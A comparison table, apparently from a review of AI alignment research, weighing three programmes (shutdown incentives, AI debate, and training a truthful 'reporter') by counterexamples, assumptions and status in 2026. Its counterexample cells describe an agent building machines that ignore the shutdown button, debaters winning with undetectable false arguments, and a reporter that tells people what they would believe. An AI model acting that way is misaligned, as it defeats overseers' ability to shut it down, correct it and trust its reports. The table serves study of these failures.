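|---|---|---|---|
| Original core | Compensate the agent for shutdown | Two AI systems argue before a judge | Train a reporter to answer questions |
| Most damaging counterexample | The agent builds machines that ignore the button | A false argument in which nobody can find the false step | A reporter that says what people would believe |
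| Main changes | New cores: free refusal (Hudson), ranked objectives (Nayebi) | Same core, new rules for the debaters | New cores: anomaly detection, then estimating rare disasters |
| What the latest version assumes | Hudson: accurate scores, and interference always costs something. Nayebi: well-measured objectives and, over several rounds, little regard for the future | Stable arguments, reliable judgment of small claims, comparable computing power | Readable structure during training, and a definition of a good outcome |
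| Help with flaws it wasn't designed for | Hudson's method covers unlisted interference; Nayebi's limit on side effects may cover killing everyone | Cross-examination was useful again in 2023 | Watching training may also help the estimators |
| Position in 2026 | Several formal designs, and little evidence on whether current models need them | A theorem whose main condition needs testing on real questions | Results for simple networks, with anomaly detection mostly set aside |
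| Verdict | Progress, except for Nayebi's guarantee over several rounds | Progress, on a class of questions of unknown size | Early penalties were rescues; later work is progress on a different problem |
| Strongest disagreement | Thorstad: the problem may be much easier than the designs assume | The conditions may exclude the questions that matter | ARC: understanding the model has to come first |
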